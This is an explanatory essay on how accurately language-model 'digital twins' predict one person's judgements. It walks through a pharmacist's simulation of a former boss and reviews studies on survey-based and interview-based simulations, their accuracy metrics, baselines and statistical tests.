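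About 77% of the real votes were in favour, so a program that always guessed "for" would be right 77% of the time without knowing anything about anyone. The researchers therefore used a weighted F1 score. For each kind of vote, precision $P$ is the share of the model's predictions of that vote that were correct, and recall $R$ is the share of the real votes of that kind that it found:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

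The scores for the three kinds of vote are then averaged in proportion to how common each kind is. Always guessing "for" gives $P = 0.77$ and $R = 1$ for that vote and a score of zero for the others, so the overall score is about 0.67. The best simulation scored 0.793, which is a real improvement, but the model almost never predicted an abstention. Politicians often abstain to avoid taking sides when their national party and European group disagree.

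The model relied mostly on a politician's party. In a separate test, a smaller model given only the name scored 0.681, barely better than always guessing "for". Adding the national party raised the score to 0.722, and adding everything else raised it only to 0.728. Relying on the party makes sense for predicting votes, because members mostly follow their national parties. But it means that on a new proposal, the model extends the party's position and draws little on the individual's own reasoning.

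The simulations were also worst for politicians at the political extremes. When it was not asked to imitate a politician, the large model voted for 43 of the 47 proposals, much as the centre-left groups did. When the researchers replaced the speeches with generated ones arguing the opposite side, simulated politicians from the far left and far right changed their votes much more often than those from the centre. Kreutner and colleagues think this suggests that the model has difficulty simulating people whose views differ from its default, though they add that other differences between the speeches, such as length, could have played a part.

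Two studies of American officials give more support to the reply about long records, with similar limits. In *Toward a digital twin of U.S. Congress*, Helm, Chen and colleagues (2025) had simulated members of Congress write social media posts. For 16 of the 100 members they examined, a statistical classifier could separate generated posts from real ones no better than it could separate two batches of real posts. The researchers then had the simulations write posts about 13 pieces of legislation and predicted each member's vote from the known votes of members whose generated posts were similar. The median accuracy was 87%, but on some bills the method did worse than assuming that everyone votes with their party. The accuracy also came partly from colleagues' votes, and the researchers did not test whether a simulated member, asked directly, would give the right vote.

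Helm and Dassori (2026), in *A Persona-based Rate Action Index*, simulated 17 members of the committee that sets American interest rates, using their speeches, testimony and other public statements. The first task was to rank the members from most to least in favour of high rates. The simulations' ranking had a rank correlation of 0.63 with the members' reputations, where 1 would mean the same order. Averaging numerical representations of each member's past statements, without any simulation, also gave 0.63. Simulating a person may therefore add nothing when their opinion is already in the record.

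The second task came closer to extension. Helm and Dassori gave the simulations the inflation and unemployment figures at different dates between 2022 and 2025, along with statements the members had made before each date. A simple rule based on the simulations' answers correctly predicted whether the committee would raise, hold or cut rates 69% of the time, compared with 47% for always guessing the most common outcome. This suggests that recorded statements can help to predict new decisions. However, the 69% is for the committee's decisions, and mistakes about individual members can cancel out. The underlying model, GPT-4o mini, also dates from 2024, so it may have learned the outcomes of some meetings in pre-training.

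Predicting someone's views on new questions looks harder when they have no public record. *What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs* (2025) reports tests in which models were given some of a person's beliefs and demographic details, then predicted whether that person would agree with a new proposition. The models averaged 58.5 out of 100 on politics, 59.4 on philosophy and 65.7 on religion, compared with about 50 for models without this information. Religion may have been easiest to predict because people who hold one religious belief tend to hold related ones.

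Models also seem to overstate how much people of the same type agree. In *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, researchers gave seven models the profiles of 277 professional philosophers, including their specialities, and asked for each person's positions on philosophical questions. The simulated answers varied less than the philosophers' real ones. This is a problem if the pharmacist wants to ask Margit because she doesn't think like other senior pharmacists.

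When a simulation extends someone's views wrongly, the reasons it gives may not reveal the mistake. Kreutner and colleagues warn that their models produced plausible arguments, with details from a politician's real life, for positions the politician did not take. The details can all be true, because most people's lives can support more than one conclusion. A simulated Margit could tell the pharmacist to stay because she kept her pension, or to leave because she regretted refusing a job, and his colleagues would recognise her in either answer.

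## How to measure a match with one person's judgement

To find out whether the simulation judges as Margit does, the pharmacist has to compare its answers with answers she has really given. Suppose that in her last year at the hospital, Margit and the other senior pharmacists in the region filled in a questionnaire about working life. It asked how important various things were to them, from 0 (not at all) to 100 (extremely). The pharmacist has her copy. He keeps it from the chatbot, asks the chatbot to fill in the questionnaire as Margit, and compares the results. He also looks up the item mean of each question, which is the average answer that people in general give to it, in this case the other senior pharmacists. Four of the questions, with invented numbers, look like this:

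| How important is it to ... | Item mean | Margit | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| take time over a job offer | 60 | 85 | 64 |
| check an unclear prescription | 90 | 95 | 88 |
| see colleagues outside work | 40 | 25 | 43 |
| have an impressive job title | 30 | 10 | 31 |

### Why the average person scores so well

A common measure of the match is accuracy, which Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, define as one minus the mean absolute difference between predictions and answers, divided by the range of the scale:

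$$A = 1 - \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lvert \hat{y}_i - y_i\rvert}{\text{range}}$$

Here $y_i$ is a real answer, $\hat{y}_i$ is the predicted answer, and $n$ is the number of answers. On a scale from 1 to 7 the range is 6, so a prediction of 6 for someone who answered 5 has an accuracy of 1 − 1/6, or 0.833. The simulation's predictions of Margit's four answers are off by 21, 7, 18 and 21 points. The average error is 16.75 points out of 100, so the simulation's accuracy is 0.83.

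That sounds better than it is, because even a random guess is rarely at the wrong end of a scale. When Peng and colleagues compared people with their digital twins in 19 new studies, random answers had an accuracy of 0.629.

Accuracy can also look too low, since people do not always repeat their own answers. Many researchers therefore divide a simulation's accuracy by the accuracy with which the person reproduces her own earlier answers:

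$$A_{\text{relative}} = \frac{A_{\text{simulation}}}{A_{\text{retest}}}$$

If Margit filled in the questionnaire again a month later and her new answers differed from the old ones by 6 points on average, her retest accuracy would be 0.94. The simulation's relative accuracy would be 0.83 / 0.94, or 89%. *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known figure of this kind, that simulations built from interviews were 85% as accurate as the participants themselves. The simulations matched the participants' answers on 69% of the survey questions, and the participants matched their own answers on 81% when asked again two weeks later. Retest accuracy was similar, at 81.72%, in *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a public collection of survey answers for building digital twins.

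A third measure is the correlation across questions for one person. It shows whether the simulation gives high answers where she gives high ones and low answers where she gives low ones:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (\hat{y}_i - \bar{\hat{y}})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (\hat{y}_i - \bar{\hat{y}})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}}$$

The bars mark averages over the questions. A correlation of 1 means the two sets of answers rise and fall in exact proportion, and 0 means they have no linear relation. The simulation's correlation with Margit is 0.95.

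The pharmacist could get almost the same scores without the simulation by using the item means as his predictions of Margit. The item means have an accuracy of 0.84, a relative accuracy of 89% and a correlation of 0.93 with her answers, compared with 0.83, 89% and 0.95 for the simulation. Yet they contain no information about her and would be the same for any other senior pharmacist in the region. The simulation's scores therefore don't show that the chatbot captures her particular judgement, although they would persuade most people that it does.

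Item means do well because Margit, like most people, is close to average on most questions. Their miss on each question is the distance between her answer and the average, so the average miss is small. Dividing by her retest accuracy doesn't change the comparison, because it raises both scores by the same factor. The correlation is high because the average answer varies from question to question. For example, nearly every pharmacist thinks an unclear prescription matters more than a job title, so anyone who knows that will put Margit's answers in roughly the right order.

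Psychologists found this problem long ago in people who judge strangers. As *Is what is beautiful good and still more accurately understood?* explains, someone can form an accurate impression of a stranger's personality by knowing what people are typically like, since most strangers resemble the typical person. Researchers therefore separate normative accuracy, or seeing how a person resembles the average, from distinctive accuracy, or seeing how she differs from it. *Intrapersonal Behavioral Coordination and Expressive Accuracy During First Impressions* concentrates on distinctive accuracy, partly because the average profile is also flattering, so a judge who is merely kind can seem perceptive. The pharmacist wants distinctive accuracy too, since he could ask any senior pharmacist nearby for the typical answer.

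### Telling one person from another

One remedy is to correlate across people for a single question. For the question about job offers, the researcher collects the answers of a few hundred people and the prediction for each of them, then checks whether the people with higher predictions also gave higher answers. A prediction that is the same for everybody gets no credit because it does not vary. Research on human judges uses both this correlation and the correlation within one person. *Accuracy in Judging Others' Personalities* calls the first trait accuracy and the second profile accuracy.

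The two correlations can differ greatly on the same data. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, tested six models on the participants of *Twin-2K-500*. Across each person's answers, the correlations were medium to large. Across people on a single item, most were below 0.30, and for about half of the tasks they were no higher than random predictions could produce.

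Predictions can correlate well across people without being close to their actual answers. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people with similar demographics who rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. A simulation given only their demographics might predict 3 for both. One given much more information about them might predict 3 and 5. Each prediction is still one point off, so accuracy has not improved, but the second simulation correctly identifies which person feels less in control.

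The pharmacist can't calculate this correlation, because he has only one Margit. The correlation measures how well a method works across many people, and the method might work much better or worse for her.

### Taking an answer apart

In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) give the clearest account of what a simulation has to predict about one person. They split every answer into parts in three steps.

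The first step is to split each person's answer into the item mean and that person's deviation from it. Margit rates taking time over a job offer at 85. The item mean is 60, so her deviation is +25. The simulation predicted 64, a deviation of +4, which is in the right direction but less than a fifth of the actual size. Its accuracy on this question is still 0.79, compared with 0.75 for the item mean alone.

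Ahn and colleagues therefore subtract the item mean from both the answer and the prediction before they compare them. Let $d$ be the real deviations and $\hat{d}$ the predicted ones. Their score is the squared correlation between the two, over all pairs of a person and a question:

$$R^2 = \text{Corr}(d, \hat{d})^2$$

This is the share of the variance in people's deviations that a linear rule based on the predictions could explain. (Variance is the average squared distance from the mean.) Margit's deviations on the four questions are +25, +5, −15 and −20, and the simulation's are +4, −2, +3 and +1. The score is 0.04, so the simulation with an accuracy of 0.83 explains 4% of the variance in Margit's deviations on these questions. This score has a flaw too, because correlation ignores the size of the deviations. If the simulation's deviations were all a tenth of hers, it would score 1 while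 still predicting answers close to the average.

The second step divides the deviation into stable signal and noise. Suppose Margit answers 79 the next time, and her answers would average 82 over many repetitions. Her stable signal is then +22. The noise was +3 the first time and −3 the second, perhaps because of her mood or a colleague's recent bad experience. No simulation can be expected to predict the noise.

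In practice nobody asks the same question dozens of times, but two rounds of answers from many people are enough to estimate the shares. If the noise in one round is unrelated to the noise in the other, only the stable signal can make the two sets of deviations correlate. With $S$ for stable signal and $N$ for noise, the correlation between the rounds is

$$r_{tt} = \frac{\text{Var}(S)}{\text{Var}(S) + \text{Var}(N)}$$

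A perfect predictor would predict $S$ exactly but could not predict $N$, so the highest $R^2$ that any predictor could reach, called the retest ceiling, is also $r_{tt}$.

A person's own earlier answer falls short of that ceiling because it contains noise too. Margit's two answers differ by 6 points, but a prediction of 82, halfway between them, would be only 3 points off each time. A very good simulation could therefore score above 100% on relative accuracy, which is another weakness of using the person's retest as the 100% mark.

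The third step splits the stable signal into a general tendency and a question-specific part. Some people rate nearly everything as more important than others do. If Margit's stable answers run 2 points above the item means over the whole questionnaire, then 2 of her 22 points come from this habit and the other 20 concern job offers in particular. Her first answer is now fully accounted for:

$$85 = \underbrace{60}_{\text{item mean}} + \underbrace{2}_{\text{tendency}} + \underbrace{20}_{\text{question-specific}} + \underbrace{3}_{\text{noise}}$$

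The 20 points are the reason to ask Margit about a job offer rather than someone else. They are also the hardest part to predict from a general description of her.

### How much of a person the simulations recover

Ahn and colleagues applied these steps to four public datasets, using predictions from the original researchers' simulations. For comparison, they also predicted each answer using other participants' average answer to the same question.

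| Data and model | Accuracy of the simulation | Accuracy of the item mean | Variance in deviations explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| The new studies by Peng and colleagues (GPT-4.1) | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.4% |
| *Twin-2K-500* (GPT-4.1-mini) | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.3% |
| American election survey of 2016 (GPT-3) | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.8% |
| Social science experiments (fine-tuned Qwen2.5) | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.8% |

Accuracy runs from 0 to 100. Its definition differs slightly between datasets, so scores are comparable only within a row. In every row, the item mean is more accurate than the simulation, by 1.1 to 2.9 points.

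The simulations contain some information about individuals, but too little to make up for the model's errors about the average. When Ahn and colleagues took the data from Peng and colleagues and scored the predictions for each participant against another participant's answers, the explained variance fell from 4.4% to at most 0.036% across 10,000 reshuffles.

Low scores could mean that people answer inconsistently. *Twin-2K-500* can test this because its participants answered some of the questions twice, about four weeks apart. Stable signal made up 61.2% of the variance in deviations, and the rest was noise. The simulation explained 5.3% of the variance, about 9% of what an ideal predictor could explain. Of the 61.2 percentage points, 6.4 came from general tendencies and 54.8 were specific to the question. The simulation recovered about a third of the general tendency and about a tenth of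 the question-specific part. The participants' own earlier answers, which the model had not received, recovered 58% of the question-specific part.

A simulation can score a high percentage and still predict people's answers less accurately than the item mean does. When Ahn and colleagues recalculated relative accuracy for *Twin-2K-500*, the simulation reached 89.0% of the participants' retest accuracy, while the item mean reached 92.6%. They also reviewed 52 empirical papers that used models in place of human participants. In 35 of these, the researchers checked only whether averages matched, and in 11 they also compared how widely the answers spread. In the other six, they compared predictions with each participant's own answers to several questions, but none of these six papers reported how well the item mean would have done.

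A simulation could reproduce every answer in a population and assign them all to the wrong people, so matching the spread of answers doesn't show that it matches individuals. In one study, fine-tuning made a model's predictions more varied without making them match individuals better. Peng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on participants' earlier answers, and the spread of its predictions rose from 63% of the human spread to 93%, but the question-specific signal it recovered fell from 4.3 percentage points of the variance to 1.7.

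Longer descriptions helped somewhat. In the new studies, GPT-4.1 explained 0.1% of the variance in deviations with no information about the person, 2.2% with demographic facts, and 4.4% with a full record of the person's earlier surveys.

The result was much better for political opinions. On ten questions about whether the participants themselves supported various policies, the simulation recovered 13.4 percentage points of question-specific signal, out of about 56 that were stable. On 29 questions unrelated to these policies, it recovered 0.4 points, out of about 50. Similarly, in the election survey the model explained about a fifth of the variance in people's ideology and party identification but 0.05% of the variance in patriotism. The most likely reason is that a person's party predicts much of their other political opinions, as it did for votes in the European Parliament. Party may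 help little in predicting views about when to leave a job. Ahn and colleagues caution that they cannot tell from their comparison whether the records lacked the relevant information or the model failed to use it.

Some evidence suggests that the model left information unused. Ahn and colleagues also tried ridge regression, a much older statistical method that predicts a number as a weighted sum of other numbers and penalises large weights. From the same survey records, it explained 9.0% of the variance in deviations in the new studies and 15.4% in *Twin-2K-500*, two to three times as much as the language models. The comparison favoured the regression, because it was trained on other participants' answers to each target question, which the language models had not seen. Even so, it reached only a quarter of the retest ceiling. Either the 500 survey answers lacked most of what is particular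 to a person, or they contained it in a form that a weighted sum cannot use.

Someone could object that the item mean is an unfair baseline for the same reason, since it requires real people's answers to the question at issue, and a user rarely has those. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* leaves such baselines out for this reason. The objection is partly reasonable if the aim is to save the cost of a survey. It is weaker for the pharmacist. If the chatbot is mainly estimating what senior pharmacists think, its answer may be useful to him, but he should not take it for Margit's opinion.

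The item mean is not always the best predictor. Most of the models in the table are old, and Park and colleagues have since rerun their study with Claude Opus 5.5. On five personality traits, scored from 1 to 5, predicting the average for everyone was off by 0.65. Simulations built from interviews and surveys were off by 0.47, and the participants' own retest was off by 0.30. So a recent model with detailed material about a person can predict how they differ from others, at least for traits that questionnaires measure well. But in economic games with real money, none of the prompted simulations predicted people's choices better than the average did. The pharmacist is asking about a choice and has only one paragraph about Margit, so the personality result may not apply to his case.

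### A test on twenty past decisions

Published averages don't show how well his own simulation of Margit works, but he could test it without a questionnaire. He worked under her for four years and kept notebooks, so he can list twenty decisions she made between two options, such as whether to ring a consultant at night about a dose, whether to report a trainee's mistake, or which of two applicants to hire. Nobody published these decisions, so the model cannot have learned them in pre-training, but he also has to keep any email that mentions them out of the prompt.

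He should take the decisions in order from the notebooks, because the ones he remembers best are probably the ones that surprised him. He should describe each situation as it stood beforehand, without hinting at how it turned out. Ideally, a colleague who doesn't know what Margit did would write the final wording. He should ask each question in a new conversation so that earlier replies don't influence later ones. He should also settle on one description of Margit in advance, because if he tries six and keeps the one with the best score, part of that score will be luck.

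For each decision he also needs a guess at what most people would do, to use in place of the item mean. He could put the twenty cases to a few senior pharmacists who never met Margit and take the majority view. Or he could ask the same model what most senior pharmacists would do, without mentioning her in the prompt, which would show how much his paragraph about her adds. Either way, he should write the guesses down before he looks at her decisions.

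Suppose the simulation is right 14 times out of 20 (70%) and the guess 13 times. The pharmacist can't safely conclude from this that the simulation has passed, or that it predicts better than the guess.

The 70% is an estimate from a small sample, and the usual way to show its uncertainty is an interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side, which here runs from 50% to 90%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that such intervals are unreliable for fewer than a few hundred cases. They generated many small tests in which they knew the true success rate, and the usual 95% intervals contained it less than 95% of the time. If the simulation got all twenty right, the interval would shrink to a single point, as if twenty cases had proved it infallible. One alternative that Bowyer and colleagues recommend is the Wilson interval. With $\hat{p}$ for the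 observed share, $n$ for the number of cases and $z = 1.96$, it is

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

If a simulation matches the person's judgement in 14 out of 20 cases, the 95% confidence interval for its true match rate runs from 48% to 85%. It could plausibly do no better than a coin toss or as well as a close friend.

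To compare the simulation with the guess, the pharmacist should look at the cases one by one. Where the two agree, they are both right or both wrong, so the case favours neither. Suppose they agree on fifteen decisions, eleven of them correctly. Each decision had only two options, so on the other five exactly one of the two is right. The simulation is right on three and the guess on two. If both were equally good, each disagreement would be like a fair coin toss, and the simulation would win at least three out of five half the time.

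An interval for the difference gives the same impression. For paired right-or-wrong results like these, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends a method by Bonett and Price. It adds one imaginary win to each side before calculating. If $b$ is the number of disagreements the simulation wins and $c$ the number it loses, then

$$\tilde{b} = \frac{b+1}{n+2}, \qquad \tilde{c} = \frac{c+1}{n+2}, \qquad (\tilde{b} - \tilde{c}) \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\tilde{b} + \tilde{c} - (\tilde{b} - \tilde{c})^2}{n+2}}$$

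With $b = 3$, $c = 2$ and $n = 20$, the interval runs from −19 to +28 percentage points, so the simulation could be much worse or much better than a guess at what most people would do. If the same rates continued, he would need about 400 decisions for the interval to exclude zero, which is more than most people can list for a former boss.

Twenty cases can still expose a bad simulation. If it was right 7 times and the guess 13 times, and it lost seven of their eight disagreements, the pharmacist would have good reason to distrust it, because a fair coin would do that badly less than 4% of the time. Twenty cases might also be enough to identify a very good simulation. If there were five disagreements and it won them all, the probability of doing so by luck would be 1 in 32.

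In the seven decisions that the guess got wrong, Margit did something most people would not have done. These are the yes-or-no counterpart of her deviations. The simulation was right on three of the seven (Wilson interval 16% to 75%). It also wrongly predicted something unusual in two of the thirteen cases where she did the ordinary thing. The pharmacist may learn more from the simulation's reasons for these nine decisions than from its total of 14 correct predictions. He can see, for example, whether it found the consideration that moved her or reached the same choice for a reason she would have rejected.

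The twenty decisions may also provide less evidence than twenty independent ones. If eight of them were about the same quarrel over the rota, one correct or mistaken assumption about it could make the simulation right or wrong on all eight. Because most of the decisions concern doses, trainees and rotas, even a perfect score would be weak evidence of how well the simulation extends her views to a job offer.

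## What comparisons of people and their simulations found

The pharmacist has one simulation of Margit and twenty of her decisions to test it on. Researchers have compared thousands of people with their simulations on hundreds of questions, usually giving the model far more information about each person than he could give about Margit. Their results show what he can reasonably expect, though they can't establish how well his chatbot predicts her.

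### The first encouraging figures

The well-known figure of 85% relative accuracy comes from a study by Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), now titled *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. An AI interviewer talked to each of 1,052 American adults for about two hours, asking for their life stories and views on society. The participants then answered the General Social Survey (a long-running survey of American attitudes), filled in a personality questionnaire and played economic games for real money. A model predicted each participant's answers with that person's interview transcript in its prompt.

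A year later, *Twin-2K-500* reported a similar figure, 88%, for digital twins built from questionnaires. In early 2025, 2,058 Americans answered 500 questions about their personality, reasoning, opinions and attitudes to money. The researchers held back the answers to 88 questions and gave the rest to GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model. In 40 of the 88 questions, participants said whether they would buy a given product at a given price. The others came from classic experiments on biases in judgement.

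The twins predicted the missing answers with 71.7% accuracy, compared with 81.7% for the participants' own retest. But random guesses were 59.2% accurate, which is 72% of the retest figure, and Ahn and colleagues found that the mean answer to each question is a better predictor than the twins. The researchers tried more than a dozen variations, with other models, formats and instructions, and accuracy stayed within a few points.

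Some of the twins' errors came from answering factual questions more accurately than people do. In one experiment, participants saw a high or a low number and then estimated how many African countries belong to the United Nations. People's estimates usually move towards a number they have just seen. About 10% of participants gave the right answer, 54, compared with 98.8% of the twins, and the first number had no effect on the twins' estimates. The twins' answers to political questions also differed from the participants'. About 45% of participants supported deporting more people who were staying in the country illegally, compared with 26% of twins. Overall, the twins reproduced about half of the effects that the experiments found in people.

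Even the successes are hard to interpret, because these experiments are famous. A model that learned their results in pre-training could predict how people in general respond without using any information about the person.

### New questions for the same people

Several of the *Twin-2K-500* researchers therefore joined colleagues from other fields to run a harder test, which they call a mega-study. Between April and June 2025, Peng and colleagues invited the same participants to join 19 new studies, and 1,784 did. The studies covered subjects such as online privacy, luxury goods, misinformation and hidden fees. The researchers registered 164 outcomes in advance, including how likely someone was to share a particular headline or apply for a particular job. *Science Advances* published the results in 2026.

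Each twin was GPT-4.1 prompted with one person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions, about 30,000 tokens. It then answered the same new questions as the person. For comparison, the model also answered the new questions with only 14 demographic facts about each person, such as age, education, income and party, and again with no personal information.

| What the model had | Accuracy | Average correlation across people |
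|---|---|---|
| The full record | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Demographic facts only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, without a model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

On a seven-point scale, an accuracy of 0.748 corresponds to an average error of 1.5 points. Giving the model the full record reduced the error by less than a tenth of a point compared with giving it no personal information. For predicting individual answers, the record's hundreds of answers about personality, reasoning and money added almost nothing to the demographic facts, and the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

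The full record was more useful for telling people apart. (The correlation without personal information is above zero because some participants saw different versions of a question.) The twins' correlation was positive for 157 of the 164 outcomes, so they contained some information about individuals. But 0.197 is a weak correlation, which Peng and colleagues compare to the one between height and intelligence. If answers followed a normal distribution, twins with this correlation would put two randomly chosen people in the right order about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

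The twins told people apart better on questions about reasoning, technology, personality and conflict. They did worse on political questions and when one answer was more socially acceptable than the others. By contrast, Ahn and colleagues found that simulations recovered most about people's support for policies. The results probably differ because the studies used different kinds of question. Peng and colleagues counted only 12 outcomes as political, and some of these measured what participants thought of people who donate to both parties. Someone's party is a good guide to which policies they support, but perhaps a much weaker guide to how they judge such a donor.

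### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues then analysed the twins' errors and described five patterns. They had not registered these analyses in advance, so the patterns are less certain than the figures in the table, although earlier research had found similar ones.

The twins' answers were too much alike, which the researchers call insufficient individuation. For 154 of the 164 outcomes, the twins' answers varied less than the participants' own. In one study, 400 participants rated the fairness of charges such as hotel resort fees. Their average rating was 3.28 out of 7, and the twins' average was 3.27, but the standard deviation, a measure of spread, was 1.24 for the participants and 0.62 for the twins. The twins would therefore have been useful to a researcher who wanted only the average, but a participant who found such fees outrageous would probably have had a twin that rated them only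 mildly unfair. Across all the studies, the twins' answers were closer to those the model gave without any personal information than to those of the people they represented.

The twins' answers were even closer to those of the model given only demographic facts, which suggests stereotyping. The news release in Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'* describes this as answering like an average woman rather than an individual woman. In the study of fees, conservative participants were less willing than liberal ones to let the government regulate prices. Among the twins, support for regulation fell about twice as steeply from liberal to conservative. A conservative who is angry about resort fees and wants a law against them is therefore likely to get a twin that opposes such a law.

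The twins were also more accurate for participants with more education and higher incomes, and for those with moderate political views and moderate religious attendance. Peng and colleagues call this representation bias. Similarly, the simulations of the European Parliament were worst for politicians at the extremes.

The fourth distortion, ideological bias, extends beyond party politics. The twins' answers expressed more trust in other people and more comfort with technology than the participants' own answers did. In one study, 999 participants read job advertisements, some of which said that an algorithm would screen the applicants. Mentioning the algorithm lowered participants' expectation of a sociable workplace by 0.59 points on a seven-point scale, but lowered the twins' by only 0.09. The twins also leaned more than the participants towards a supportive employer over a prestigious one.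 If the same lean affects the pharmacist's chatbot, part of its advice to stay on the wards may come from the model rather than from Margit.

Finally, the twins were hyper-rational, meaning that their answers showed more knowledge and better reasoning than people's. The study of fees included a quiz on what each fee is for, with four options per question. Participants got 52% right and the twins got 99.9%. The prompt had told the model to account for "human cognitive limitations, uncertainty, and biases", but the model evidently still used what it knew. A simulated Margit might similarly reason from details of pension law that the real Margit never learned.

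When the twins did show human biases, they were sometimes not the ones participants showed. People often stay with whichever option has been preselected for them, which psychologists call a default effect. In the mega-study, participants showed this effect when choosing a green electricity plan but not when deciding whether to become organ donors, while the twins showed it for organ donation but not for electricity. The model had probably learned the published result of the organ donation test, which is a classic, whereas the electricity test was new. Similarly, prompts to think about accuracy made the twins more selective about sharing false headlines, as earlier research would predict, but did not make participants more selective.

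Users who know about these distortions may still struggle to correct for them, because they are hard to anticipate. Peng and colleagues asked 68 people, mainly academics, managers and students, to predict the results of five experiments for participants and for twins. The forecasts for participants were consistent with the real effects in all five experiments, but the forecasts for twins were consistent with the twins' effects in only two.

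### Was the model at fault, or the records?

Ahn and colleagues had left this question open. Peng and colleagues investigated it by giving the same records to XGBoost, a standard statistical method that combines many small decision trees. Like the ridge regression that Ahn and colleagues tried, XGBoost learned from other participants' answers to the target question. Even with 650 of these answers, the correlation between its predictions and people's real answers stayed below 0.29. The records therefore probably lacked much of the information needed to predict those answers, although a better method might find something that XGBoost missed.

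In the same comparison, XGBoost needed answers from about 180 participants before its correlation matched that of the twins, which had been given no one's answers to the question. A twin is a better starting point than a random guess if nobody has yet put a question to real people, but it is a poor replacement for asking them. The twins' average answers were typically about a third of a standard deviation away from the participants' averages, and Peng and colleagues calculate that a sample of around ten real people would estimate the average about as well. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* makes a related objection to most tests of twins, which measure how well a twin predicts answers that researchers already have. This doesn't establish how many new answers researchers could do without.

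Peng and colleagues tried replacing GPT-4.1 with GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro, but none did significantly better. Centaur, a version of Meta's Llama model that other researchers had trained on ten million choices from psychological experiments, did worse. The highest correlation from any set-up was 0.232, which Peng and colleagues got by making GPT-4.1 choose its tokens with as little randomness as possible. A summary about a tenth as long as the full record did roughly as well as the full record.

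### Better data and a newer model

People who defend these simulations can reply that the mega-study tested only one kind of record and used models that are now old. The best evidence for this reply is the latest version of Park and colleagues' interview study, which uses Claude Opus 5.5 and compares predictions made from different kinds of information about the same participants. The table shows the share of 150 survey questions on which each prediction exactly matched the participant's answer.

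| Basis of the prediction | Answers matched |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer to each question | 59.3% |
| A paragraph the participant wrote about themselves | 59.7% |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Answers to other survey questions | 69.3% |
| The two-hour interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers together | 72.8% |
| The participant's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

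With both sources, the simulations closed about two thirds of the gap between the accuracy of always giving the most common answer and the participants' own consistency. This is much better than any result in the mega-study. Simulations based on the paragraph did no better than always giving the most common answer, even though the participants were describing themselves. That is a bad sign for the pharmacist, who wrote about someone else from memory.

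Park and colleagues also tested for the distortions that Peng and colleagues had described, and found most of them in simulations built from demographic facts. These simulations agreed with the person on 61% of answers and with a generic simulation, which had no personal information, on 75%. Simulations given the interview and survey answers agreed with the person on 73% and with the generic simulation on 64%. They were also closer to the individual than to the demographic stereotype, though only by 3.6 percentage points, and had almost no political lean. Their answers had 87% of the spread of the participants' answers, up from 70% for the demographic simulations. Differences in accuracy by education and income shrank to no more than the differences in how consistently the participants themselves answered.

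The improvement may come more from the data than from the newer model. With interviews alone, Claude Opus 5.5 did hardly better than OpenAI's GPT-4o in the 2024 version of the study (69.4% against 69%), though this is a rough comparison because the participants' own consistency also differs slightly between the versions. The noticeable gain came from adding survey answers to the interviews. Fine-tuning also helped. Qwen3.5-27B, a much smaller open model, reached 75.2% after fine-tuning on other participants' interviews, surveys and answers to the target questions, but only 62.2% when demographic facts replaced the interviews and surveys.

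The kind of question probably explains much of the difference from the mega-study. The General Social Survey asks about politics, religion, work and family, which people mention when they tell their life story. Participants had stated the answer to about one in ten of the survey questions in the interview, and for about four in ten the interview gave the model some basis for inferring it. For instance, a participant who says she is a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. The mega-study asked about app ideas, digital certificates for handbags and other things that the earlier questionnaires hardly covered.

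Peng and colleagues objected that nobody outside the project could tell how much the interview questions overlapped with the survey. Park and colleagues answer that they screened all 54,694 pairs of survey and interview questions and removed 27 survey questions that were too similar to interview questions. They also accept that a long interview about fashion would be little use for predicting someone's exercise habits. They did not try Claude Opus 5.5 on the mega-study's questions, so it isn't clear how much better a recent model would do there.

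Some of the researchers have a financial interest in the results. Three of them founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of people and has raised $100 million, and a fourth holds shares in it. A fifth co-founded another simulation company. The researchers designed the study and collected the data before either company existed, but revised the study afterwards. They share the survey data with academics who apply for it, but have not released the interviews. By contrast, anyone can download the mega-study's data and check its results.

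Their study also suggests that an interview shorter than two hours can still be useful. When they deleted a random 80% of each transcript, the simulations still matched 67.1% of answers. Bullet-point summaries of the interviews did nearly as well as the full transcripts, at 68.7%, so the simulations seem to rely much more on what people said than on how they said it. If Margit agreed to talk for half an hour about her working life, the pharmacist would have much better material than his paragraph.

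### Rearranging the evidence

*From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) used the *Twin-2K-500* data with a program that learned which earlier answers were relevant to each kind of prediction, and in which direction they pointed. The model was therefore not given a person's whole record for every question. On the same people and questions, the share of exactly correct answers from GPT-5.4-nano, a small OpenAI model, rose from 57.3% to 62.3% in one round of answers and from 55.8% to 62.6% in the other. These percentages are not comparable with the 71.7% in the original study, which gave partial credit for near misses. The method also lets a reader see which answers a prediction rests on.

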